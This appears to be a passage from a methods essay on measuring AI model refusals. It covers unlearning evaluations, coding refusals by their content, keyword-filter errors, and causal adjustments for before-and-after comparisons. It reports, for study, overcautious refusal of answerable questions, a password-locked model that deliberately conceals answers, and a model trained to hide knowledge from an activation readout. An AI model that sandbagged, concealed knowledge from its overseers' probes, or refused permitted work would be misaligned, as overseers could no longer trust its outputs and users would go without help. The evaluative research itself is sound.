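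Answers to yes-or-no questions are even easier to misread. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, used such questions to distinguish removing a fact from burying it under false ones, which they call obfuscation. They compared an obfuscation method, which trains a model on invented material about a person, with their own method, which trains it to give every option in a multiple-choice question equal probability. On open questions about the people concerned, the obfuscated model usually answered wrongly and refused 9.23% of the time. The model trained with their method refused 92.72% of the time, so they added "You must answer Yes or No" to its prompt for the yes-or-no test.

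The obfuscated model said yes to every question about these people, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose correct answer was yes and none of those whose correct answer was no. An evaluator who asked only about true statements would have concluded that its knowledge was perfectly preserved. The other model said yes to 77.60% of the true statements. If all its responses were a yes or a no, it also said yes to 58% of one set of false statements and 66% of another. The test of knowledge is how much more often a model says yes to true statements than to false ones. For this model the difference is small, and with only 23 true statements in the test, it could easily be due to chance.

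Multiple-choice tests showed that the obfuscated model had kept almost a third of what the original model knew, even though it answered open questions wrongly. With five options, where chance is 20%, the original model scored 74.26%, the obfuscated model 36.73% and the model trained with the new method 18.86%. After correcting for chance, these scores correspond to knowing 68%, 21% and none of the answers. The obfuscated model's results varied widely, and on questions about one pair of people it scored 71.79%, well above the original model's 48.72%.

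The new method's low score is less conclusive than it looks, because Sun and colleagues trained the model to spread its probabilities evenly on multiple-choice questions about these same people. The model may have learned only to respond that way to that format, much as another model learns to refuse. Its near-random responses to yes-or-no questions are better evidence, since it wasn't trained on those. Sun and colleagues see no clear boundary between obfuscating knowledge and removing it, and argue that enough false material would amount to removal.

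Open questions do not offer options, so the chance of a lucky guess is harder to calculate, but repeating the question helps to detect lucky guesses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each try. In eight independent tries, it has a 57% chance of being right at least once, but only about a 0.04% chance of being right five times or more. An evaluator who counts a fact as known after a single success will mistake many guesses for knowledge. Requiring success in most tries, as Calderon and colleagues do, largely prevents this. The evaluator has to use the same number of tries and the same pass mark for the before model.

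Repeating a question does not expose a guess if the model makes the same guess each time. A model that guesses London as the birthplace of every English writer it has little information about will be right every time about the writers who were born there. The evaluator has to ask a different question to expose the guess.

### Approaching the same fact from another side

If a model refuses to say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* but includes the novel when listing Jane Austen's works, it evidently hasn't lost the fact. Related questions can get an answer when the refusal is tied to a particular wording. Asking several also makes it less likely that the model is right by luck, since a guess that fits one question will rarely fit the others.

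Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built a test of unlearning around this idea. They took facts from public databases, each linking two things by a relation, such as a film and its director. For each fact they wrote a direct question, paraphrases, an inverse question that starts from the other end, and questions that require combining the fact with one or two others. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly before unlearning, so a later failure indicates a change. During unlearning, the models trained only on the direct questions.

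Dahal and colleagues' main score is 1 minus the overlap between the response and the correct answer. A refusal, a wrong answer and gibberish can all score 1, so they record refusals separately. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a method called ICU scored 1.000 on direct questions, but the refusal rate was 71.5%. On unrelated facts that the model should have kept, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.728 to 0.273. A general increase in refusal would produce much the same pattern, so the perfect score does not show that the model lost the target facts.

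Inverse questions revealed a different kind of incomplete removal. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the original answer less likely, raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on direct questions from 0.253 to 0.985 with no refusals, where a higher score means worse answers. But the score on inverse questions fell from 0.364 to 0.322, so the model answered them slightly better than before. It had stopped giving the answers in the direction it was trained on, but it could still connect the same two things when asked in reverse.

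A correct response to an inverse question strongly suggests that the model still knows the fact, but a failure may only mean that the question was harder. Failures are especially ambiguous when a question combines several facts, because the model may have lost any one of them or failed to put them together. Evaluators should therefore use only related questions that the before model answers reliably. Even then, these questions are safer for finding withheld answers than for proving that knowledge was lost.

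### Reading the answer from internal states

All the methods described so far depend on what the model writes or on the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Dingeto instead tests for signs of the answer in the model's internal activations. The method is adapted from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one.

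The evaluator gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its activations at the last word or word fragment of each option. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, the evaluator subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the correct one, then averages these differences across questions to get a single direction. For a new question, the evaluator treats the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction as the one the model "recognises". As few as ten such known questions were enough to find a usable direction in one model.

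Dingeto instructed eight models to contradict what they knew, and the readout still picked out the correct option 70–87% of the time. On questions the models did not know the answer to, it did so 28–40% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. The readout also worked on a model that another research group had trained to perform well only when given a password, picking out the correct option for 93% of the answers the model concealed.

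The readout can do better than repeated sampling. On trivia questions where a model had given both a correct and a wrong answer, the readout chose the correct one 71% of the time. Choosing the model's most frequent answer was right 56% of the time, and chance was 42%. A model may therefore be able to identify a fact quite reliably even if it states it only occasionally, though recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

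Dingeto uses the readout to separate concealment from erasure. Knowledge is concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring the answer back without changing the model's parameters, and erased if no such trigger can. This criterion refers only to the model's behaviour, so it tests the readout independently, and the two agreed well. The unlearning method RMU reduced the readout's accuracy on the affected questions from 85% to 39%, compared with 35% on questions the model had never known. On other models, the drop was sometimes only partial, and for one of them the readout's accuracy was still 46–51% after unlearning.

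By this criterion, the withheld answers in the constructed example are concealed, because the model gives them when forced to answer. One such success is enough to establish concealment, but an answer that doesn't return can only provisionally be called erased, because an evaluator can't try every prompt. Evaluators who claim real loss should therefore state which elicitation methods they tried.

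The readout has limits as a test of whether a refusal hides knowledge. It can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it never had, so it needs the model from before training for comparison. It also needs a list of candidate answers. Dingeto showed that a model can be trained to hide the signal from the readout while keeping its abilities. In these experiments, the concealing models chose a wrong option instead of declining, so we don't yet know whether the readout works equally well on a model trained to say "I don't know".

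An answer that no prompt can recover may still be stored in the model's parameters. Dingeto notes that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge that unlearning methods appear to erase. RMU misdirects the model's internal representations, and the readout needs those representations intact, so a low reading may mean that the knowledge is scrambled rather than absent. The difference matters mainly to a developer who wants to repair the damage. If brief retraining also restores answers that were not in the retraining data, the model probably still held them in some form. If it restores only the answers in that data, the model may have relearned them.

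## When is a refusal contentless?

Forcing a model to answer can show whether it could have correctly answered a question it refused, but an unanswerable question has no correct answer. For those questions, the evaluator has to judge the refusal by its wording and needs a rule that two people would apply the same way.

One usable rule is that a refusal is contentless if it would make just as much sense, unchanged, as a reply to an unrelated question. For example, "I'm not able to answer that" works equally well whether the question is who wrote *Starlight Reverie* or how tall Kilimanjaro is. "I know of no novel with that title" has content, because it would make no sense as a reply to the Kilimanjaro question. The unrelated question should be on a different subject, because this second reply would fit a question about any other novel.

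The rule settles most refusals at once, but some responses need a further decision. The responses below are constructed.

| Question | Response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | "I don't know." | Contentless refusal |
| What does the tent cost after the 20% discount? (The text mentions only the discount.) | "The text does not give the price." | Informed abstention |
| In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | "She won only two." | Informed abstention |
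| How many metres does James run in a week if he runs three sprints three times a week? | "You haven't said how fast he runs." | Specific refusal, wrong reason |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | "I'm not certain, but I believe it was Helen Marsh." | Unsupported answer |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, and when did it appear? | "It appeared in 1987, but I can't name the author." | Partial answer |
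| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | "The novel the novel the the novel" | Broken output |

"I don't know" is easy to classify as contentless, but "I don't know who wrote *Starlight Reverie*" is harder because it wouldn't fit the Kilimanjaro question unchanged, even though the extra words only repeat what the user asked. The coder should ignore such repetition and treat the refusal as "I don't know". Otherwise, a model that repeats the question in every refusal would never receive the contentless label.

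The table codes "The text does not give the price" as informed abstention because it identifies which figure is missing from the calculation. If the question were "What does the tent cost?", the same reply would nearly repeat the question. Coding it as informed abstention would still be reasonable, because the user can check whether the text gives the price. But a model could learn to reply "The text does not give …" to everything and complete the sentence with words from the question. The coder should count these replies separately and check how often they also appear when the text contains the answer.

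A refusal that gives the wrong reason needs its own code, separate from contentless refusal and informed abstention. For example, a model might decline to say how far James runs because the question doesn't give his speed. This refusal has content because it is specific to the question. But it doesn't deserve credit as informed abstention, because James's speed has no bearing on how far he runs, and a user who supplied it would be no nearer to an answer.

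A response that hedges and then answers is coded as an answer, because a user who reads "I believe it was Helen Marsh" comes away with a name. Partial answers are harder to code, because the model declines one part of the question and may invent an answer to another, as it does with the publication date in the table. The simplest treatment is to put partial answers in a separate category and check whether counting them as answers or as refusals changes the conclusion.

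Broken output would pass the copying test, since it makes equally little sense wherever it is copied, but the model has not declined to answer. An evaluator who counted such output as a refusal would mistake damage to the model for caution.

### Well-judged refusals without content

The contentless label describes only the wording of a single response. To judge whether the model was right to decline, an evaluator needs to see the pattern across many questions. A model that replied "I don't know" to every unanswerable question and answered all the others would have perfect judgement, even though all its refusals would be contentless. The search agent that Park and colleagues trained showed some of this judgement. It always declined with the same word, "unknown", but mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

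In their main test for *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used answerable questions and unanswerable ones, which had a missing condition, a false premise or no known answer. For each unanswerable question, they recorded separately whether the model declined and whether it also gave a clarification that matched a reference explanation of the problem.

The open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 47.2% of the unanswerable questions and only 12.7% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were far from random. But it gave a matching clarification for only 2.3% of the unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues then added five worked examples to the prompt, one of them an unanswerable question with a clarification. The refusal rates barely changed (45.9% and 12.5%), but matching clarifications rose to 36.7%. The model could evidently explain many of its refusals once it had seen that an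 explanation was wanted, so its earlier refusals were not proof of blind caution.

A refusal can also be specific to the question and still give a bad reason. For example, a model might refuse a question by saying "There is no novel called *Pride and Prejudice*", which is false.

In a before-and-after comparison, both models should receive the same instructions about explaining a refusal. If only the later model's prompt asks for reasons, its share of informed abstentions may rise without any improvement in its judgement.

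### How published schemes divide refusals

Researchers have drawn the lines in different places, partly because they wanted to measure different things. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, needed to know whether steering made a model abstain. They sort responses into six categories:

- a substantive answer, whether or not it is correct
- an explicit refusal
- a rejection of the entity or premise in the question
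- a statement that the answer is unknown or uncertain
- a claimed inability, such as lacking access to the information
- anything else

The four middle categories count as abstention. A language model classifies each response using the question and a reference answer, with no information about whether steering was on. Its instructions give a substantive answer priority over any abstaining language, so a hedged answer counts as an answer. Che and Li used a second judge for a few other measurements. That judge has a seventh category for mixed or partial answers, and its instructions place malformed output under "other".

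These categories sort refusals by the kind of reason a model gives, not by how specific the reason is. A refusal that rejects the question's premise will nearly always be informed abstention. But "I don't know" and "No record survives of who built this bridge" both fall in the "unknown or uncertain" category, and only the first could also answer an unrelated question. An evaluator who adopts the six categories still has to apply the copying test within them.

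*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) comes closer to that test, although it studies safety refusals. It divides each refusal into a boilerplate statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale that explains it. It then distinguishes request-specific rationales from generic ones. In reply to a request about counterfeiting, a request-specific rationale begins by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal, while a generic one says that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. The generic version would fit almost any request to break the law. A refusal with several sentences of explanation can therefore be as contentless as a bare apology.

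Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on either request-specific or generic rationales, then tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The model complied with 80% of these requests after training on specific rationales and 66% after training on generic ones, though training on specific rationales also made it slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. They did not test whether specific rationales would also reduce refusals in which a model wrongly claims not to know the answer.

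*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics benchmark, sets a stricter standard for its 99 problems that have contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer. A model scores only if it gives a "diagnostic refusal", stating that the problem has no well-defined answer as written or lacks necessary information. A refusal that ignores whether the problem makes sense is marked wrong, just like an invented number. The best model averaged 49.49% over three attempts, but this score alone does not show how many failures were bare refusals and how many were confident answers. The diagnostic standard is looser than the copying test in one respect. The grading rules describe a brief explanation only as ideal, so "This problem is ill-posed" might pass, although the same sentence could be given in response to any other mathematics problem.

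Liang and colleagues give partial credit instead. When they train their own model, a bare "I don't know" to an unanswerable question receives a reward of 0.3, and a clarification that matches the reference adds 0.7. The trained model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions and gave a matching clarification for 55.1%. The difference, 13.0% of the questions, could be contentless refusals or refusals with the wrong reason. One of their example questions states that cos(arctan *x*) = *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. If a model declines but cites something inessential, it has detected that there is a problem but has not identified it.

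Both the training reward and the reported results also depend on language models that compare each clarification with a reference. A question may have more than one valid objection, so these models may reject a good clarification that differs from the reference. The figures are a safer guide to the gap between how often a model declines and how often it explains why than to the exact rate of good explanations.

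### How often models name the right reason

Muhamed and colleagues tested more directly whether a model picks the right reason for refusing. In *RefusalBench*, a model must either answer or pick a refusal code for one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for opinion or prediction that facts can't settle. A refusal counts as correct only if the code matches the defect the researchers introduced.

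With a single passage, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the right code in 73.0% of the cases where it should have refused. With several passages, its score fell to 36.1%. DeepSeek-R1 did best there, at 47.4%, and in the remaining cases it either failed to refuse or named the wrong reason. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 more tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

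The models' most common mistake was to choose "missing information", especially when the real defect was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. Some of these answers were reasonable. For example, when a question asks about average income across a city and the passage gives only two people's salaries, the defect is coded as the wrong level of detail, but "missing information" is also a fair description that would help a user. The scores therefore probably understate how often the models had a sensible reason. On the other hand, choosing from a list of six is easier than finding the defect unaided. The list also leaves no room for a contentless refusal, but a model that picks "missing information" whenever it is unsure has still learned a stock reply, though one that gives a reason.

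This is a further argument for coding separately whether the reason is correct. Otherwise, an after model that attached the same plausible reason to every refusal would appear to have become much better informed.

### Mistakes made by keyword filters

Reading thousands of responses is slow, so researchers often look for refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, checked such a filter by hand while studying how tests for social bias treat refusals. The filter flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. It flagged 67 of 360 responses from three small open models, and 63 of the 67 were refusals.

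The other four were substantive answers, 495 to 1,353 characters long, that contained one of the phrases after the opening. All 54 responses that opened with a refusal phrase were real refusals, as were nine of the 13 where the phrase came later. A filter that checked only the opening would have avoided the four errors but missed those nine refusals.

The length criterion did no harm in this data, because it flagged no responses beyond those the phrases had already caught. It would work badly on short factual questions, where it would record a correct answer such as "Jane Austen." (12 characters) as a refusal.

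In the audit, 94% of the responses the filter flagged were refusals, which is its precision. The audit cannot measure the filter's recall, the share of all refusals that it flags, because any refusals it missed are among the unflagged responses. Kashif and colleagues searched those responses for other refusal phrases and found no refusals, but this could find only phrases they thought to search for. Reading a random sample is better. If a coder had read 100 of the 293 unflagged responses and found no refusals, then at 95% confidence up to about 3% of the unflagged responses could still be refusals, or roughly nine in addition to the 63 found.

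Missed refusals distort a comparison most when they are concentrated in one group. In a second set of responses, Kashif and colleagues found 20 refusals that the original filter had missed because the model had typed "can't" with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. With these refusals counted, the model refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans, rather than the 1.15 times first measured.

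### When the after model refuses in new words

The same thing can happen when comparing a model before and after an intervention, since the intervention may change how the model words its refusals as well as how often it refuses. In Kim and Kim's experiments, a model trained on rationales alone responded to a request for help with blowing up a house by explaining that this was illegal and dangerous. It never said "I can't", so a filter built around that phrase would miss the refusal.

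Let *B* and *A* be the true numbers of contentless refusals from the before and after models, and let *s* and *t* be the shares of them that the coder catches. If the coder makes no false detections, then

measured rise = *tA* − *sB* = *s*(*A* − *B*) − (*s* − *t*)*A*

The first term is the true rise, reduced by the coder's ordinary misses. The second is the extra loss from the new wording, and it grows with the number of refusals the after model gives.

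In a constructed case, separate from the earlier example, the before model gives 40 contentless refusals to unanswerable questions and the after model gives 240. The coder catches 95% of the before model's refusals (38) and 70% of the after model's (168), so the measured rise is 130 instead of 200. Of the missing 70, 10 come from the coder's ordinary 5% miss rate and 60 from the after model's new wording.

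The effect on the conclusion depends on how the coder classifies the missed refusals. If the coder records them as unsupported answers, the fall in unsupported answers is understated by 70, and the intervention looks worse. If the coder sees that they are not answers but fails to recognise them as contentless, they are recorded as informed abstentions. The fall is then correct, but 72 of the after model's refusals are wrongly counted as well explained, compared with 2 of the before model's.

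If a coder misses refusals on answerable questions, the model can appear to have lost knowledge. In the constructed example with 1,000 answerable questions, the after model refused 400. If the coder marked 40 of those refusals as wrong answers, wrong answers would rise from 100 to 140 and accuracy on attempts would drop from 83.3% to 78.1%. The evaluator would also leave those 40 questions out of the forced run. If the model knew the same share of them as of its other refusals, the forced run would miss 19 withheld answers, and the fall in correct answers after forcing would be 39 instead of 20.

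A filter can also count too many responses as abstentions. Che and Li coded the same responses with their rubric and with an older rule that searches for phrases. Before steering, the rubric gave 132 abstentions out of 400 and the phrase search gave 130. After steering, the counts were 316 and 369, so the phrase search put the rise at about 60 percentage points instead of 46. Hedged answers or malformed output could explain the gap, because the rubric doesn't count them as abstentions even if they contain a matching phrase. Comparing the two methods only before steering would not have revealed the problem.

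### Coding both models blind

A coder who knows that a response comes from the improved model may read a vague refusal more generously. The best protection is to mix both models' responses in random order, remove any sign of which model produced them, and have at least two people code a sample independently. A recurring phrase may still identify the improved model, but blinding removes the most obvious source of bias. Identical responses to the same question should also receive identical codes, as in Che and Li's procedure.

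Model judges can then code the rest if the evaluator checks them against the human sample. On 574 responses, Che and Li's two annotators agreed on 89% of the six-category labels. The judge's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on abstentions and on other responses, was 0.94. Its F1 score for the worst category was 0.73, so it was better at detecting abstention than at identifying every category. These figures may be slightly too high, because Che and Li also used the 574 responses to develop the rubric.

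Raw agreement can mislead when one category dominates. If 90% of responses are answers, two coders who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. With 89% observed and 82% expected, κ is only 0.39. Kim and Kim report a kappa of 0.81 between their model judge and human coders, on a task that included partial refusals.

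The evaluator should report agreement, precision and recall separately for the before model and the after model, since a pooled figure can hide that a coder does well on one and badly on the other. The random sample should include responses the filter did not flag. The evaluator can then correct each model's count by multiplying the number of flagged responses by precision and dividing by recall. In the constructed case, precision is 100% and recall is 70%, so the 168 flagged responses give 168 / 0.70 = 240, the number of refusals the after model actually gave.

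## How is generic refusal removed from the measured fall?

After coding the responses, the evaluator can estimate how much of a fall in unsupported answers comes from generic refusal. The estimate uses the other half of the constructed example, in which both models receive the same 500 unanswerable questions.

| | After: unsupported answer | After: informed abstention | After: contentless refusal | Total before |
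|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: unsupported answer | 110 | 50 | 140 | 300 |
| Before: informed abstention | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Before: contentless refusal | 5 | 5 | 90 | 100 |
| Total after | 125 | 125 | 250 | 500 |

Unsupported answers fall from 300 to 125, or from 60% of the questions to 25%. Contentless refusals rise by 150 and informed abstentions by only 25. The evaluator can't simply subtract the 150 as generic refusal, because a model may use the same contentless wording every time it declines a question it should decline. The evaluator can adjust the raw fall of 35 percentage points in three ways, each of which measures something different.

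### Dropping contentless refusals from each run

The simplest adjustment is to drop every contentless refusal and recalculate the rate from the remaining responses. The before model then gives unsupported answers in 300 of 400 responses (75%) and the after model in 125 of 250 (50%), a fall of 25 points. These rates measure how often each model gives an unsupported answer when it engages with the question.

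Published rates can depend heavily on whether refusals stay in the denominator. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models writing code refer to software packages that don't exist. It reports the share of package references that are invented, which refusals don't affect. It also reports the share of all responses that contain an invented reference, which refusals lower. GPT-5.4-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, declined or returned no usable code 31.51% of the time, compared with 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding those responses from the second measure would raise GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 46% and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 1%.

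In the constructed example, the rates of 75% and 50% cover different sets of questions. Of the before model's 400 remaining responses, 160 are to questions for which the after model gave a contentless refusal, and 140 of those 160 are unsupported answers. Removing all 160 lowers the before model's rate from 75% to 66.7% without changing any of its answers. So 8.3 points of the 25-point fall come from comparing different sets of questions.

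### Keeping only questions that neither model refused without content

The evaluator can avoid that problem by keeping only the 240 questions where neither model gave a contentless refusal. On these, the intervention reduces unsupported answers from 160 (66.7%) to 120 (50%), a drop of 16.7 percentage points. Fifty unsupported answers became informed abstentions, and ten informed abstentions became unsupported answers.

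Grouping all 500 questions in the same way shows where the raw fall came from.

| Contentless refusal from | Questions | Unsupported before | Unsupported after | Part of the 35-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 240 | 160 | 120 | 8 |
| Only the after model | 160 | 140 | 0 | 28 |
| Only the before model | 10 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Both models | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fall of 16.7 points on the 240 questions equals 8 points across all 500. Another 28 points come from questions that only the after model refused without content. The table doesn't justify calling the 8 points real improvement and the 28 points generic refusal. If the after model had learned to recognise invented novels and always replied "I don't know" to them, all of that improvement would be in the 28 points.

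### Why removing refusals selects questions

Both of these adjustments remove questions according to how the models responded, and the intervention affects those responses. Suppose an intervention makes the model give contentless refusals to 100 more questions and changes nothing else. If all 100 had received unsupported answers before, dropping contentless refusals lowers the rate of unsupported answers from 75% (300 of 400) to 66.7% (200 of 300). If all 100 had received informed abstentions, the rate rises to 100% (300 of 300). The adjusted rate can therefore rise or fall even when none of the remaining responses change.

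Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, met this problem when testing whether models that grade other models' work return the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. On one task, which used passages about COVID-19, one model declined about a quarter of the items and others declined none. Rewording can also affect whether a model gives a verdict at all, so they treat refusal as an outcome of the change and report how often exactly one of two wordings led to a refusal. The equivalent figure in the constructed example is 170 of 500 questions, or 34%, so removing refusals could easily distort the comparison.

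In one of the datasets Kashif and colleagues used to test for social bias, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals left 17 responses about North Koreans to compare with 40 about Americans, and hid the difference in refusals. Including them didn't help, because most of the scoring methods treated a refusal as unbiased. On a measure based on a list of biased words, including refusals lowered the ratio of North Korean to American scores from 2.16 to 1.95, which made the model appear less biased against North Koreans even though it refused more prompts about them. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the score for completed responses. Evaluators of unsupported answers can likewise report the rise in contentless refusals, from 20% to 50%, beside any adjusted rate.

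In statistics, this is the problem of adjusting for something that happens after treatment. According to Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022), comparing people with the same observed value of such a variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is essentially random given the treatment and background characteristics.

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) proposed a different way to group people, by what would happen to them both with the treatment and without it. Since the treatment can't change which group a person belongs to, comparing outcomes within a group is fair.

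In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) illustrates the idea with an invented trial of a drug's effect on quality of life two years later. Some patients die before then.

| Patients who would survive | Share of patients | Average quality of life with drug | Average quality of life without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 20% | 900 | 700 |
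| Only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – |
| Only without the drug | 20% | – | 800 |
| In neither case | 20% | – | – |

The drug improves quality of life by 200 points for the patients who would survive either way, the only ones whose quality of life is defined both with and without it. Yet the drug appears harmful if we compare all survivors, whose quality of life averages 700 with it and 750 without it, because it keeps alive many patients whose quality of life is poor. Dropping contentless refusals is the same kind of mistake, because it compares the responses that remain in each run when the intervention helped determine which ones remain.

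In a real trial, each patient either receives the drug or does not, so researchers can't see which group a patient belongs to. With language models, an evaluator can ask both models the same question and observe both outcomes. The four rows of the earlier table are the principal strata of the constructed example, and the 240 questions correspond to the patients who would survive either way. The fall of 16.7 points is therefore a genuine effect of the intervention on those questions. If the models' responses vary between runs, the evaluator should ask each question several times before assigning it to a group.

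However, the effect on those questions may not be the one the evaluator needs. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* notes that when the group of people who would survive either way is small or doesn't exist, the effect on that group may be of unclear use for decisions. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asks whether the method is a goal or only a tool. Here it is only a tool, because a developer wants to know about all 500 questions, including the 160 that the after model started refusing. The set of 240 questions also depends on which after model is tested. To compare two interventions, an evaluator should use the questions that the before model and both after models engaged with. Bellibatlu and colleagues apply a similar restriction when comparing models that refuse different items.

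### How much the removed questions could matter

Suppose neither model could give a contentless refusal, so every response had to be an unsupported answer or an informed abstention. We don't know what the models would have done on the questions they refused, but we can calculate the best and worst cases. Economists call these worst-case bounds and trace them to *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990).

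The after model gave 125 unsupported answers and 250 contentless refusals. If all 250 had been informed abstentions, its rate would stay at 25%, and if all had been unsupported answers, it would be 75%. The before model gave 300 unsupported answers and 100 contentless refusals, so its rate would be between 60% and 80%. The limits on the fall are then

smallest fall = 60% − 75% = −15 points

largest fall = 80% − 25% = 55 points

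Without contentless refusals, the change in the rate of unsupported answers could therefore have been anywhere from a rise of 15 points to a fall of 55. This range is 70 points wide because contentless refusals make up 20% of the before model's responses and 50% of the after model's. The raw fall of 35 points and both adjusted figures lie within the range, so all three depend on assumptions about the refused questions.

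Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, shows how uninformative worst-case bounds can be. He studied whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised participants' wages, which can be observed only for people with jobs. More than 40% had no job after four years, and the bounds on the effect ran from roughly a 75% reduction in wages to an 80% increase.

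The range narrows if we also assume that the after model would never give an unsupported answer where the before model would give an informed abstention. The smallest possible fall is then 8 points, the part that comes from the 240 questions, and the largest is still 55. But ten informed abstentions did become unsupported answers, so to use this assumption the evaluator would have to argue that those ten changes were chance variation between runs.

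Bounds are also useful when a paper reports only totals. Lee assumed that the training programme could help some people into work or put some out of work, but not both. He then calculated what share of the larger employed group was there only because of the programme, and removed that share from either the top or the bottom of the wage range to get the two bounds. He estimated that the programme's effect on wages 90 weeks after the start of the study was between 4.2% and 4.3%.

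The same method works on the totals of the constructed example if we assume that the after model gives a refusal without content to every question that the before model refused that way. The 250 questions the after model engages with are then all among the 400 the before model engaged with, so we have to remove 150 of the before model's responses without knowing which ones. If all 150 were unsupported answers, 150 of the remaining 250 responses are unsupported, a rate of 60%. If the 150 include all 100 informed abstentions, every remaining response is unsupported, a rate of 100%. The after model's rate is 50%, so the fall on these questions is between 10 and 50 percentage points. The question-level comparison gave a fall of 16.7 points.

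This assumption is slightly wrong too, because the after model engaged with ten questions that the before model had refused without giving any content. A small violation probably does little harm here, but a large one can make the bounds misleading. In Rubin's invented trial, the true effect for patients who would survive either way is +200, but assuming that the drug never causes a death gives seemingly informative bounds of −150 to 0.

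An evaluator can also replace each refusal with a plausible response instead of using extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common response to that item. In the constructed example, we could replace each of the after model's 160 new contentless refusals with the before model's response to the same question. The after model would then have 265 unsupported answers (53%), a fall of 7 points. This method pessimistically assumes that the intervention would have improved none of those 160 responses.

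### Why forced answering does not help

Forced answering can't show what the models would have done on these questions, because any definite answer to an unanswerable question is unsupported. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' examples, the question is how much a company paid for a purchase, but the passage gives the price only as "an undisclosed sum". A model forced to name a figure has to invent one, even if it had declined to answer because it detected that the price was missing.

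If forcing turned all the contentless refusals into definite answers, the before model would have 400 unsupported answers (80%) and the after model 375 (75%). This fall of 5 percentage points would be the same whether or not the after model had good reasons for its refusals. A model might instead point out, despite the instruction, that the passage gives no price. That would show it recognised the problem, but the forced prompt would have failed to get a definite answer.

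A more useful follow-up is to ask the model whether anything in the question is missing or false. The evaluator should ask both models, and include answerable questions, because the follow-up suggests that there is a defect. A model that objects to answerable questions as often as to defective ones is only responding to that suggestion. Even a correct explanation shows only that the model can find the defect when prompted, since it may have originally declined for another reason.

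### Estimating generic refusal from answerable questions

The remaining adjustment keeps all 500 questions. It uses the answerable set to estimate how often the intervention makes the model refuse regardless of whether it could answer, and then predicts how many of the 300 unsupported answers that habit alone would remove. If *g* is the estimated rate of generic refusal, then

predicted unsupported answers = 300 × (1 − *g*)

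The residual effect is the predicted number minus the 125 unsupported answers the model actually gave after the intervention. It measures how much of the fall is left after subtracting the fall expected if the intervention had made the model refuse unanswerable questions only as often as a chosen group of answerable ones.

The result depends heavily on which questions from the constructed answerable set supply *g*.

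| Answerable questions used | Refused by after model (*g*) | Predicted unsupported rate | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previously correct | 200 of 700 (28.6%) | 42.9% | 17.9 points |
| All previously attempted | 360 of 950 (37.9%) | 37.3% | 12.3 points |
| Previously wrong | 160 of 250 (64.0%) | 21.6% | None |

Using the rate on previously wrong questions gives a prediction below the observed 25%, so generic refusal would account for the entire fall. The residual disappears whenever *g* is at least 58.3%, which is enough to reduce 300 unsupported answers to 125. The calculation is slightly conservative because 15 of the 125 are new unsupported answers to questions outside the original 300.

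The best estimate of generic refusal is the refusal rate on questions the model answered correctly before the intervention. Since the model could answer these questions, refusing them is unlikely to reflect better judgement. The intervention is partly meant to teach the model to refuse questions it would get wrong, so counting those refusals as generic would subtract some of the improvement the evaluator is trying to measure.

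Only the refusal rate on previously correct questions gives the right result in both of two extreme cases. If an intervention worked perfectly, the after model would answer every question it could and refuse all the others. The refusal rate on previously correct questions would be 0%, so the whole fall would remain as a residual effect. The rate on previously wrong questions would be 100%, which would attribute the entire fall to generic refusal. The rate on all attempts would be 26.3%, which is still too high. If the after model instead refused 40% of all questions at random, all three rates would be about 40% and the residual would be about zero, as it should be.

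The rate on all attempts also depends on how difficult the answerable questions are. If half of the before model's attempts had been wrong, instead of 250 of 950, the same refusal behavior would give a rate of 46.3%, and the residual would be 7.2 points instead of 12.3. The estimate would change because the test was harder, even though the after model was no more prone to generic refusal.

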